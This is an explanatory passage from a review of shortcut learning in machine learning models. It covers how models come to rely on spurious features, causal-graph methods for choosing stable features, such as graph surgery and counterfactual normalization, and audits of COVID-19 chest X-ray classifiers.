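Whether a feature causes the target does not determine whether it is a shortcut. Lung opacity does not cause COVID-19, and p-tau217 in the dementia graph does not cause dementia, yet experts may have good reason to trust both. The shipyard job causes lung disease but is unreliable. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) summarizes Bellamy and colleagues' definition of a shortcut as a feature whose correlation with the label is non-causal and therefore unreliable. That summary doesn't fit the original essay, which includes a shortcut that causes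 the target.

Shortcuts also differ from leaked information, which is in the training data but won't be available when the model makes its prediction. A discharge code for sepsis may have the same relationship with sepsis at every hospital, but staff enter it after the patient has left. The watermark is available at prediction time and fails for another reason. The two problems overlap when developers treat the time of prediction as part of the setting, as with the clinicians' orders in the sepsis records.

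In machine learning, "shortcut" often implies that the feature is easy to learn. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers use "spurious" and "shortcut" almost interchangeably, but tend to say "spurious" when a badly constructed dataset created the association and "shortcut" when models readily rely on the feature.

Murali, Yu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Early Training Dynamics* that a spurious feature is a shortcut only if it is easier for the model to learn than the target, and they criticize the causal account for omitting this condition. They imagine a model that sorts images of numbers into even and odd. If every odd number in the training images comes with a white patch, the model will use the patch. If every even number comes with a small composite number in the corner and every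 odd number with a prime, the model will probably ignore the corner, because recognizing primes is harder than telling odd from even.

They tested this with pairs of images stacked one above the other. In training, both images perfectly indicated the correct class. The researchers then blanked out the top image to see whether the model had learned the bottom one. Accuracy stayed at 99% when the bottom image was a coat or a dress and the top image was an airplane or a car, which are harder to classify than the clothes. When the top image was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier, accuracy fell to 51%, about the level of guessing. The result was less clear when handwritten digits were paired with an easy white patch. Accuracy without the patch averaged 69% and varied widely between runs.

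Under this definition, a feature can be a shortcut for one model but not for another. For example, a network that ignores the order of its inputs cannot use a clue that depends on position. Li and colleagues' definition also depends on the model, because it compares how strongly a trained model's errors follow one feature versus another. Such definitions help explain what a model has done, but they are less useful to developers who must decide what to exclude before they have a model, and who may later switch to a different one.

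A recent formal definition avoids this dependence. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none. The paper's models predict which of two search algorithms will be better at finding the lowest value of a mathematical function. The algorithms in the main test use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the scale without changing the order doesn't affect how they search, but it does change many of the features that describe the function.

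The model with all the features had an R² (1 means perfect prediction) of 0.85 on ordinary test functions but only 0.23 on stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot change scored 0.45 on both. The researchers could prove which information was irrelevant because they knew exactly how the algorithms worked, but doctors rarely understand a disease that well.

The formal definition is also narrower than the causal one, because it excludes shortcuts that weaken but remain informative. At the clinic that prescribes donepezil early, 25% of patients on the drug develop severe dementia, compared with 11% of the others. Unless p-tau217 already accounts for that difference, the prescription is still informative there and would not count as spurious under the formal definition. But a model that had learned at the other clinic how the prescription relates to severe dementia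 would be badly wrong at this one.

### Why models learn shortcuts

The argument for removing shortcut features assumes that a flexible model uses any feature associated with the target. The simplest reason to expect this is that the best possible predictor for the training data uses any shortcut that adds information about the target. The watermark adds information because lung opacity leaves some doubt about who is infected, and knowing the hospital reduces it.

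Models also use shortcuts that add nothing, which this reason does not explain. In a popular test called Waterbirds, a model sorts pictures of birds into water birds and land birds, and most water birds appear against water. The bird's body alone determines the answer, so a model could reach perfect accuracy without using the background, but models trained in the usual way rely on it anyway.

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the problem in a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs. One input always matched the label. Another matched it in only 90% of the training cases but was ten times larger, and the other 298 inputs were random noise. After training on 1,000 cases, the model classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the larger input matched the label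 only 10% of the time.

They traced the failure to the margin, a model's score for a case, counted as positive if it favors the correct class. Standard training keeps increasing the margins even after every answer is right. Over time, this favors the solution that gives every case a margin of at least 1 with the smallest overall weights. Since the shortcut is ten times larger than the reliable input, a weight of 0.1 on the shortcut contributes as much as a weight of 1 on the reliable input. The shortcut gives the wrong answer in about 100 training cases, and the model gets those right by memorizing their noise.

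Under the causal classification, the noise inputs are irrelevant features, which Bellamy and colleagues expect a model to discard given enough data. With 1,000 cases, this model needed them to make up for the shortcut's errors. When Puli and colleagues changed the training objective to discourage very large margins, the model relied on the input that always matched the label, and test accuracy became nearly perfect. Developers could apply this remedy without knowing which feature was the shortcut. But its justification assumes that some reliable feature determines the answer, and lung opacity does not determine whether a patient has COVID-19.

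Hermann and colleagues distinguished two reasons a model might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the model can extract the feature. They built artificial datasets with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was less accurate but more available, for example because its numerical values were larger. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its values were 64 times larger, neural networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and linear models showed little of it.

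That last result seems to conflict with the linear model of Puli and colleagues, probably because their data had hundreds of noise inputs that the model could use to memorize exceptions, whereas Hermann and colleagues built their artificial datasets from the two features alone. In bird photographs, Hermann and colleagues found that networks again used the background more than its predictivity justified. Shrinking the background or removing its color made the networks more accurate on birds in unusual surroundings.

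*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) suggests that large margins are not the whole cause. It studies linear networks trained on clustered data, where most cases belong to clusters in which the shortcut matches the label. It shows that the network learns the directions of large clusters faster and that those directions can still dominate after training, even when margins are controlled. Cluster size matters because cases vary within clusters. In the paper's formula, if two clusters are one unit from the center and the variance is also one, a cluster with 45% of the cases receives a weight of 0.31 and a cluster with 5% receives 0.05. With no variance, the weights would be equal.

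*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyzes a model in which a network initially learns the shortcut faster than the core feature if the shortcut's strength multiplied by (2α − 1) exceeds the core feature's strength. Here α is the share of cases in which the shortcut matches the label. The shortcut must be more than about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature if α is 95%, and more than five times as strong if α is 60%.

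If a network learns a shortcut before the true rule, the shortcut's advantage can become permanent. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) studied a label that depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone. A third input usually matches the label. They proved that a small neural network learns the third input first and exponentially fast. If exceptions to the shortcut are rare enough, the network then fails on almost all of them, even with roughly as much data as it would need to learn the true rule without the shortcut. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the number of inputs grows. With a fixed share, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule but retains the shortcut.

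How a network is trained also affects which features it relies on. Li and colleagues trained networks on colored digits and found that the networks used color first and shape later. Adding random noise to the images increased the reliance on color, while training on smaller batches of examples reduced it. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports a preference for easy features in transformers too, the type of network behind current language models.

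Developers also need to worry about shortcuts that are hard to learn, because a model can still learn them when it has enough training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe the model, plus extra bits for its inaccuracy on each case. Suppose that a model based on reliable features takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.1 extra bits per case, while one that also recognizes each hospital's watermarks takes 5,000 bits and needs no extra bits. The reliable model gives the shorter description up to 40,000 cases, and the watermark model does beyond that.

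The researchers tested the theory on handwritten digits, first with an unreliable color and then with watermarks that identified the setting but required the network to memorize many patterns. In the color scenario, networks relied on color when they had little data and on the digit's shape when they had more. In the watermark scenario, they used shape at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermarks as the data grew. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed amounts of data at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976. These amounts do not carry over to hospitals, because the experiments used artificial images with cleanly separable features.

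A model therefore does not always use a feature associated with the target. In the domino experiment, networks did not use a perfectly predictive image because it was harder to learn and added no information. But when a shortcut does add information, more data from the same hospitals can make a model more likely to use it, no matter how obscure it is. Excluding a shortcut that adds no information does not reduce accuracy in principle, so developers do not need to predict whether a network would have used it. Excluding one that adds information reduces accuracy unless its path breaks, so experts need to be right that it will.

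## Using a causal graph to decide which features to drop

Before training, developers can use a causal graph to test whether a set of features is stable. They check whether any process that differs between settings has an open path to the target.

### Unstable edges and the test for a stable set

In *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms*, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022) call an arrow an unstable edge if its strength can differ between settings. If the whole mechanism that produces a variable can differ, every arrow into that variable is unstable. They cite a study in which a model used one hospital's records to predict whether patients would die within three years. For 68% of laboratory tests, the time of the order was more predictive than the result. Ordering times depend on hospital policy and doctors' preferences, so an arrow from a patient's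 illness to the timing of a test is unstable. An arrow from the illness to the test result depends mostly on the body, so it is more likely to be stable.

The procedure for choosing features has four steps:

1. Draw the causal graph, including important variables that nobody records.
2. Mark the edges that may differ between the specified settings.
3. Choose a set of candidate features and list the open paths from them to the target.
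4. Keep the set if none of those paths contains an unstable edge. Otherwise, drop a feature and list the paths again.

Developers have to list the paths again because dropping a feature can open paths that it had been closing. Subbaswamy and Saria show this with a larger version of their meningitis example. Smoking, which nobody records, raises the risk of both meningitis and heart disease. Patients with heart disease take beta blockers, and heart disease, beta blockers and meningitis all affect blood pressure. The link between smoking and heart disease differs between hospitals, so that edge is unstable:

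meningitis ← smoking → heart disease → beta blockers → blood pressure

The algorithm starts with all four candidate features (age, heart disease, beta blockers and blood pressure) and examines the shortest paths first. Heart disease has a path of two arrows to meningitis through smoking, and one of those arrows is unstable, so the algorithm drops heart disease. Conditioning on heart disease had closed the longer paths through it. Without it, beta blockers and blood pressure each have an open path through heart disease and smoking to meningitis, so the algorithm drops them too, leaving only age.

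The general rule is Theorem 1 of Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria. The probability of the target given a set of features is stable if the mechanism that generates the target is stable and no open path from those features to the target contains an unstable edge. The first condition fails for hospitals A and B, where 40% and 5% of patients had COVID-19, if the graph does not contain the cause of that difference. The mechanism for COVID-19 then differs between the hospitals, so no set of features meets the theorem's conditions.

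Read literally, the theorem's condition also holds for some sets that are not stable, such as p-tau217 in the dementia example. The path from p-tau217 through nerve cell loss to severe dementia contains no unstable edge, and nerve cell loss leads to dementia in the same way at both clinics. Yet a high p-tau217 level meant a 55% risk at one clinic and a 33% risk at the other, because the clinics differ in what causes nerve cell loss, which is in the middle of the path.

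The proof avoids this problem by using a stricter test. It adds a marker pointing to the variable at the head of each unstable edge, as in Pearl and Bareinboim's selection diagrams, and requires that no open path connect any marker to the target. In the dementia example, an open path runs from the marker through nerve cell loss to dementia, so p-tau217 fails. Developers should use this version of the test. A set that fails may still be nearly stable, because the association along an open path can be very weak.

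### When the only stable set is empty

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, describe a case in which dropping features leaves nothing to predict with. A model estimates whether a patient has lung cancer from two recorded features, chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which is not in the records, causes lung cancer. It also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are at risk of heart disease. Lung cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it:

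lung cancer ← smoking → aspirin → chest pain ← lung cancer

Cancer and aspirin affect pain the same way everywhere, but hospitals differ in how readily they prescribe aspirin to smokers. The edge from smoking to aspirin is therefore unstable.

To illustrate the effect, suppose that 30% of patients smoke, and that 25% of smokers and 10% of all patients have lung cancer. Among patients who take aspirin, 40% of those with cancer and 5% of those without it have chest pain. Among patients who don't take aspirin, the rates are 80% and 10%. Hospital 1 gives aspirin to 80% of smokers and 10% of other patients, while hospital 2 gives it to 10% of smokers and 80% of other patients.

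Of every 10,000 patients at hospital 1, 625 have cancer and take aspirin, and 250 of these have chest pain. Another 2,475 take aspirin but don't have cancer, and about 124 of these have chest pain. A patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain therefore has a 67% chance of having cancer. At hospital 2, the corresponding counts are 110 with cancer and about 281 without, so the chance is 28%, but a model trained at hospital 1 would still predict 67%.

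Dropping one of the two features does not solve the problem:

| Features in the model | Chance of cancer at hospital 1 | Chance of cancer at hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin and chest pain | 67% | 28% |
| Chest pain only | 41% | 53% |
| Aspirin only | 20% | 5% |
| Neither | 10% | 10% |

Aspirin use is a collider between the prescribing policy and smoking, so including it as a feature opens a path from the policy through smoking to cancer. Including chest pain opens the same path, because pain is an effect of aspirin use. It also opens a path from the policy through aspirin and pain to cancer, because pain is a collider between aspirin and cancer. The only stable feature set is the empty one, and a model with no features predicts a 10% risk for every patient. Exclusion removes the unstable edge, but it also discards the fact that lung cancer causes chest pain, which is true at every hospital.

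Data from several hospitals may not reveal this. In a simulation of the aspirin graph, Subbaswamy and colleagues used data from ten settings to test an existing method that searches for stable feature sets by statistical testing. The method should have chosen the empty set, but it kept every feature in 70% of 500 runs.

### Removing a mechanism instead of a feature

Their alternative, called the graph surgery estimator, removes the prescribing policy from the calculation and keeps both features. Let K stand for smoking, T for lung cancer (the target), A for aspirin and C for chest pain. The graph implies that the probability of any combination of the four is a product with one factor for each variable:

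P(K, T, A, C) = P(K) P(T | K) P(A | K) P(C | T, A)

Only P(A | K), the prescribing policy, differs between hospitals. Deleting that factor leaves P(K) P(T | K) P(C | T, A). Nobody records smoking, so the next step is to add up the results for smokers and non-smokers. The sum of P(K) P(T | K) over both groups is just P(T), the overall rate of cancer, which leaves

P(T) P(C | T, A)

This is not yet a probability of cancer, because its values for patients with and without cancer do not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum corrects this. For a patient with pain who takes aspirin, the result is

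(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.04 / 0.085 = 47%

The estimate is the same whether the training data come from hospital 1 or hospital 2, because it no longer depends on the policy. In causal notation, it is P(T | C, do(A)), where do(A) means that someone sets aspirin use from outside. Aspirin use then gives no information about whether the patient smokes, but it still helps interpret the symptoms. A patient without pain has a 7% risk if they take aspirin, which may be hiding the pain, and a 2% risk if they do not.

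The 47% figure is stable, but it is not the true rate at either hospital. It would be correct at a hospital that prescribed aspirin without regard to smoking. Discarding an association to gain stability therefore reduces accuracy wherever that association would have held.

In a larger graph, the estimator's algorithm first identifies every recorded variable whose mechanism may differ. It then tries each combination of the other features, checks whether the necessary probabilities can be estimated from the data, and keeps the combination that predicts best on held-out training cases. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that, if the graph is right, any estimator the algorithm returns is stable, and that it finds an estimator of this kind whenever one exists. The search takes a lot of computation, since 20 other features have more than a million combinations.

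Unrecorded common causes can prevent the calculation. Suppose smoking also causes chest pain directly. The rate of pain among aspirin takers would then depend partly on how many of them smoke, and therefore on the prescribing policy. Without records of smoking, the estimator could not separate the effect of aspirin from that of smoking and would have to use the 10% average instead.

Theorem 1 excludes cases in which the target's own mechanism differs between settings, but the method has a version for them. If the effect of smoking on lung cancer varies, P(T) may vary too, so the estimator drops it and uses P(C | T, A) alone. For the same patient, this gives 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. The estimate is stable because it treats cancer and no cancer as equally likely beforehand, which is far from true here. A hospital that knows its own rate of lung cancer can put that rate back into the calculation,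 and a rate of 10% gives the earlier 47%. Without that correction, the score is more useful for comparing how strongly symptoms indicate cancer than as a probability.

### Asthma and pneumonia: when the remedy is another variable

For the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective, developers might do better to add a feature than to drop one. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount the model's history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, neural networks had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. But another system in the project, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to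 die.

The pattern was real, because asthma patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent home some of the patients who most needed care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have dropped the asthma feature, but they could not see what other such patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used 46 features from 14,199 patients to train a model that graphs each feature's effect. Asthma again appeared protective, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspected that those patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care. None of the 46 features recorded intensive care.

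Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, draw the admission policy as an unstable edge from asthma to intensive care. Intensive care in turn affects the risk of death:

asthma → intensive care → death

Asthma also affects the risk of death in other ways. Suppose that the hospital sends 95% of asthma patients and 10% of other patients to intensive care, with these death rates:

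| | With intensive care | With ordinary care | Average at this hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 5% | 25% | 6% |
| No asthma | 3% | 12% | 11% |

Asthma raises the risk under either type of care, but a model whose inputs omit the type of care can learn only the last column. If a second hospital sent 10% of its asthma patients to intensive care, 23% of all its asthma patients would die, but the model would predict 6%.

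Dropping asthma would help somewhat. If a tenth of the patients have asthma, the model would give everyone a risk of about 11%, which is still less than half the true risk for asthma patients at the second hospital. The model without asthma would not be stable either, because the policy affects the overall death rate, which in this example is 10.6% at the first hospital and 12.3% at the second. No subset of the existing features blocks the path from the policy through intensive care to death.

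Recording intensive care does close it. The model can then learn the four figures in the middle columns, which are the same at both hospitals because they do not depend on how many patients receive each kind of care. Asthma can stay in the model, where it now correctly raises the predicted risk.

A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient does not yet know what care the patient will receive, so the model can estimate the risk under a stated treatment, for example by entering "ordinary care" for every patient. In *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017), Schulam and Saria propose training models to make this kind of prediction, so that the estimated risk does not depend on how doctors treated earlier patients.

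The remedy works only if the records include every other factor that both influenced doctors' choice of intensive care and affects survival. If doctors sent the sickest patients there and nobody recorded how sick they were, intensive care would be a collider between the policy and severity, and including it would open a new path from the policy to death in the graph. The data must also contain enough asthma patients who received ordinary care. In the example, only 5% did, and a hospital that sent every asthma patient to intensive care would provide no information about the 25% figure. The real project faced a harder version of this problem because it was meant to identify who could safely stay at home, but according to Subbaswamy and colleagues, its data came from patients already in hospital.

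Asthma may also be linked to survival through other paths. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. Recording intensive care would not close that path. If asthma patients reach hospital early in every setting, the path is conserved and can stay open. The developers also need to record how long each patient was ill before arriving if access to care differs between settings.

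Adding a variable also has a limit when its values are specific to a setting. Using a graph for predicting pneumonia from chest X-rays, Subbaswamy and colleagues show that recording the hospital department would make the model stable to changes in how each department formats its images. But the model cannot learn the rate of pneumonia in a department that supplied no training data.

### Conditioning, intervening and counterfactuals

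Subbaswamy and colleagues arrange the ways of obtaining a stable prediction in a hierarchy of three levels. Each level can remove unstable edges more precisely than the one before, but it also requires stronger assumptions. Their main example is an abstract graph, which a sepsis alert can illustrate. Age affects the risk of sepsis. Doctors who suspect sepsis may order a lactate test, and sepsis raises the lactate level. Frailty, which nobody records, makes patients more prone to sepsis and also leads doctors everywhere to order more tests:

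age → sepsis → test order → recorded result ← sepsis

sepsis ← frailty → test order

The edge from sepsis to the test order is unstable, because hospitals differ in how readily they test patients who may have sepsis.

**Conditioning** means choosing which recorded features the model receives, so it includes simply dropping features. A test order has an open path to sepsis through the unstable edge. So does the recorded result, because it exists only if someone ordered the test. Developers therefore have to drop both, which leaves the model to predict from age alone. They can always train such a model on the data they have, but it can't use the stable relationship between sepsis and lactate.

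**Intervening** removes every arrow into a variable, as the surgery estimator does. If developers intervene on the test order, the model can still use the result:

P(sepsis | age) × P(result | test order, sepsis), divided by the sum of the values with and without sepsis

Suppose 2% of patients of a certain age have sepsis, and a test would find high lactate in 60% of patients with sepsis and 15% of the others. If we intervene on the test order, a high result raises the risk of sepsis from 2% to about 8%, while the order alone leaves it at 2%. Intervening also removes the arrow from frailty to the test order, so the model loses a reliable clue that the patient may be frail. This method requires records sufficient to calculate the risk under the intervention, and unrecorded common causes can make that calculation impossible.

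Developers can often carry out an intervention by weighting the training cases. In the aspirin example, 62.5% of cancer patients and 27.5% of other patients at hospital 1 take aspirin. Dividing the 250 cancer patients with aspirin and pain by 0.625 gives 400, and dividing the roughly 124 others by 0.275 gives 450. Cancer patients then make up 400 of 850, the same 47%. Subbaswamy and colleagues weighted records of 278,947 emergency department visits this way. Each visit's weight was one divided by the probability of its lactate-ordering decision, given the patient's sepsis status, age and gender. Their conditioning model left out lactate and whether anyone had ordered it.

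A **counterfactual** is the value a variable would have had if something else had been different. In the sepsis graph, the useful counterfactual is whether doctors would have ordered the test if the patient did not have sepsis. Using it as a feature removes only the unstable arrow and keeps the clue about frailty. But nobody can read it from a new patient's record, because the alert runs before anyone knows whether the patient has sepsis.

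Counterfactuals are easier to use when they remove the effect of a recorded variable. In the meningitis example, where excluding features left only age, Subbaswamy and Saria use counterfactual normalization to remove the effects of beta blockers and heart disease from the blood pressure reading. The adjusted reading still reflects meningitis, but it has no open path to smoking through the patient's prescription or heart disease, so the model can use it.

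To calculate the adjusted value, developers use the training data to estimate how much each cause changes blood pressure. Suppose they find that beta blockers lower it by 15 points and heart disease raises it by 5. A patient with both and a reading of 100 gets an adjusted value of 100 + 15 − 5 = 110. Developers have to include meningitis as a cause when they estimate these effects, or they might attribute some of its effect to beta blockers. The adjustment uses only the prescription and the heart disease, so it also works for new patients.

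The calculation assumes that the effects add up. If beta blockers lower blood pressure by 25 points in patients with meningitis and 15 in everyone else, the adjusted value will be 10 points too low for the patients the model is meant to find. This error would make them easier to spot, but an error in the other direction would make them harder to spot. When Subbaswamy and Saria added increasing amounts of random error to the adjusted values in a simulation, the adjusted model eventually did worse at the new hospital than a model that kept the unstable features.

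| Operation | What it can remove | What it needs besides a correct graph |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Whole features, along with their stable paths | Records of the features that remain |
| Intervening | All arrows into a chosen variable | Records sufficient to calculate the effect of setting that variable |
| Counterfactual | A single arrow into a variable | Usually, assumptions about the mathematical form of the effects |

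The assumptions behind counterfactuals can be especially hard to check. An experiment can show what happens when doctors give or withhold a drug, but it cannot show what the same patient's blood pressure would have been at the same moment under the other choice.

Any stable prediction that developers can get by conditioning they can also get by intervening, and any they can get by intervening can be expressed as a counterfactual. Developers who find no stable set of features therefore have reason to try interventions and counterfactuals, which are more precise, before giving up. A complete search algorithm exists for interventions, but in 2022 Subbaswamy and colleagues described finding one for counterfactuals as an open problem.

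All three operations start from a causal graph, and a missing or reversed arrow can change which features pass the test. *I-SPEC* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2020) relaxes the requirement for a complete graph by learning a partial one from data. The direction of some arrows in a partial graph is undecided, and the method looks for predictions that would be stable in every complete graph consistent with the partial one.

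### Keeping an imperfect feature

Sometimes the data lack the variables that would make a prediction stable. In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) study the case in which the direct causes and effects of the target are all unrecorded, and the available features are only indirect signs of those causes and effects. If each hidden cause or effect can vary between settings, no set of features is perfectly stable. They argue that some features with unstable paths are still worth keeping, because dropping them would make the predictions depend even more on the setting.

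The marker p-tau217 is an example. Severe dementia develops in 32.5% of patients at the clinic where half have nerve cell loss, and in 10.5% at the clinic where a tenth do. A model without the marker gives everyone the same risk, so moving it from one clinic to the other produces an error of 22 points on average. With the marker, the gap in risk between the clinics is still 22 points for patients with a high level, but only about 5 points for patients with a low level. A more accurate marker would reduce both gaps. If 99% of patients with nerve cell loss and 1% of the others had a high level, the risk for patients with a high level would be 59% at the first clinic and 55% at the second.

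Mazaheri and colleagues measure this dependence as the information the setting provides about the target once the features are known. In their simplified model, each arrow passes on either the full value of a variable or nothing. If the setting affects a hidden cause of the target, and there is an 80% chance that at least one of the features reveals that cause, keeping those features reduces the dependence by 80%.

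The opposite happens when both the target and the setting influence the hidden variable. For example, a clinician's suspicion of sepsis depends on both the patient's illness and the hospital's habits. That suspicion is a collider, and antibiotic orders are signs of it, so including the orders as a feature opens a path between the hospital and the illness. The more accurately the orders reflect the suspicion, the more the predictions depend on the hospital. Developers may therefore have good reason to keep a sign of a hidden cause such as nerve cell loss, even when it fails the test for a stable set. A sign of a clinician's suspicion can fail the same test but is a much stronger candidate for exclusion.

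## Removing shortcuts from tables and images

Once experts decide which features to exclude, developers have to remove them from the data. In a table, this means deleting a column. In an image, the feature may be a printed letter, a pen mark or the way the patient was standing, and it can overlap with the signs of disease that the model needs.

### Ways to exclude a feature

Deleting a column removes its values, but other columns may still reveal them. For example, if developers delete the column of lactate test orders but keep the results, every blank result still shows that nobody placed an order.

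Cropping every image removes the hospital watermark, which is always in a corner. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) describes a COVID-19 pipeline that finds the lungs and crops the X-ray around them, which removes some of the text near the borders. Cropping can't remove an object that lies over the lungs, such as a chest drain. Doctors insert drains to treat a collapsed lung, and *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) points out that many public X-rays were taken after this treatment. A model can learn to recognize the drain and then miss the condition in untreated patients.

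Masking covers a region of an image and leaves the rest unchanged. Developers need to mask the same region in every image. If they blacked out the corner only in images with a watermark, the black patch would identify the hospital just as well as the watermark did. They also need to apply the same mask at deployment, or the model will receive images unlike those it learned from.

Inpainting replaces the region with content generated by a model. Sourget and colleagues mention researchers who edit medical images this way, mainly to test whether a model's prediction changes. Using it to prepare training data is riskier. Software that removes a drain has to generate the lung behind it, and if it generates healthy tissue, it may also erase signs of the disease. Traces of editing could also become a new shortcut if only the treated patients' images had a drain to remove.

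Developers can also collect new data without the shortcut, such as X-rays taken before patients received a drain. DeGrave and colleagues recommend collecting and processing X-rays so that they match those of the patients on whom the model will be used. Collecting new data is likely to cost more than editing existing images, but it can deal with differences that nobody can locate in an image.

### Proxies and how to check for them

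A proxy is a remaining feature that lets a model partly or wholly recover an excluded one. If developers delete the hospital's name from a table, for example, the ward codes may still identify it. In *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023) warn that age, sex or race can bias a model even when none of these is an explicit input, because networks can detect them in medical images.

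One can check whether a feature has been removed by training a second model to predict it from the remaining data. In *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) trained networks to detect seven artifacts in photographs of skin lesions, including rulers, hair, ink and colored patches. The AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.98 on complete images, and between 0.71 and 0.98 with 90% of each image hidden. The researchers had not tried to remove the artifacts, but the result shows that a network may need only a small part of an image to detect one.

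Even if the second model succeeds, there may be no problem. In the four-hospital example from the beginning, 40% of the X-rays with lung opacity have a watermark, compared with 22% of those without it. Lung opacity therefore helps to predict the watermark, but only because both are associated with COVID-19. Whether or not there is opacity, 57% of X-rays from infected patients have a watermark, as do 18% of those from uninfected patients. Developers should therefore run the check separately for cases with and without the disease.

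A second model's failure is not conclusive either, because a stronger model or more data might succeed. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts in COVID-19 chest x-ray data sets* uses networks that each detect one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, the property is a potential shortcut. The study found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three could still contain shortcuts that none of the networks was built to detect. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) notes that even experts cannot see some cues, such as signs of a patient's race.

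### The audit of COVID-19 models

The audit behind the watermark story shows why cropping out text may not be enough. Many early COVID-19 models learned from positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the sources revealed the label. DeGrave and colleagues built two datasets to study the problem. The first combined 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital with 408 from a COVID-19 repository, which had gathered them from scientific papers and websites. The second was meant to be fairer because its positive and negative images both came from the Valencia region of Spain, but they still differed in time period and mix of hospitals.

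DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both. The AUROC was above 0.99 on new X-rays from the sources used in training, but fell to 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing. Simpler models had the same problem. The gap remained when the researchers counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them.

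To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. They also trained another kind of network to redraw negative X-rays as positive and positive ones as negative. This made the lungs cloudier or clearer, so the data contained real signs of disease that a network could learn. But it changed the left and right markers and the image borders too. The saliency maps also highlighted arrows, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, none of which radiologists routinely use to assess COVID-19.

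The researchers then altered some X-rays by hand. Replacing the side marker in one negative image with one from a positive image raised the predicted chance of COVID-19 from about one in a million to 50%. In another, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the predicted odds more than 600-fold. These are individual examples, but swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects.

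The direction of the X-ray beam was another potential shortcut. In the Spanish data, the beam passed through the patient from front to back in 58% of the images from the positive source and 5% of those from the negative source. The beam's direction affects how the whole chest looks, so developers cannot crop it out. They could restrict the data to one direction or collect new images.

Tests at other hospitals can miss such shortcuts. Networks trained to recognize the beam direction or the patient's sex were also accurate on the other dataset. If either feature is associated with COVID-19 in both datasets, using it will improve the model's score on both. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of the disease.

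### Testing models without the lungs or the lesion

Another way to look for shortcuts is to hide the part of the image that should matter and test how well a model still performs. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, covered the center of each X-ray with a black square that hid most of the lungs. They trained a network to identify which of four public datasets an image came from. For each pair of datasets, the AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.999. Most studies at the time took all their COVID-19 images from one of these datasets, so a network could have appeared to diagnose the disease by recognizing the source.

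Maguolo and Nanni also trained networks to separate the COVID-19 dataset from two others and tested them with negative images from a third. The AUROC fell to 0.68 and 0.62 for two of the datasets left out of training. When the left-out dataset contained only children's X-rays, it was about 0.4, which is worse than guessing. The networks labeled nearly all the unfamiliar images as COVID-19.

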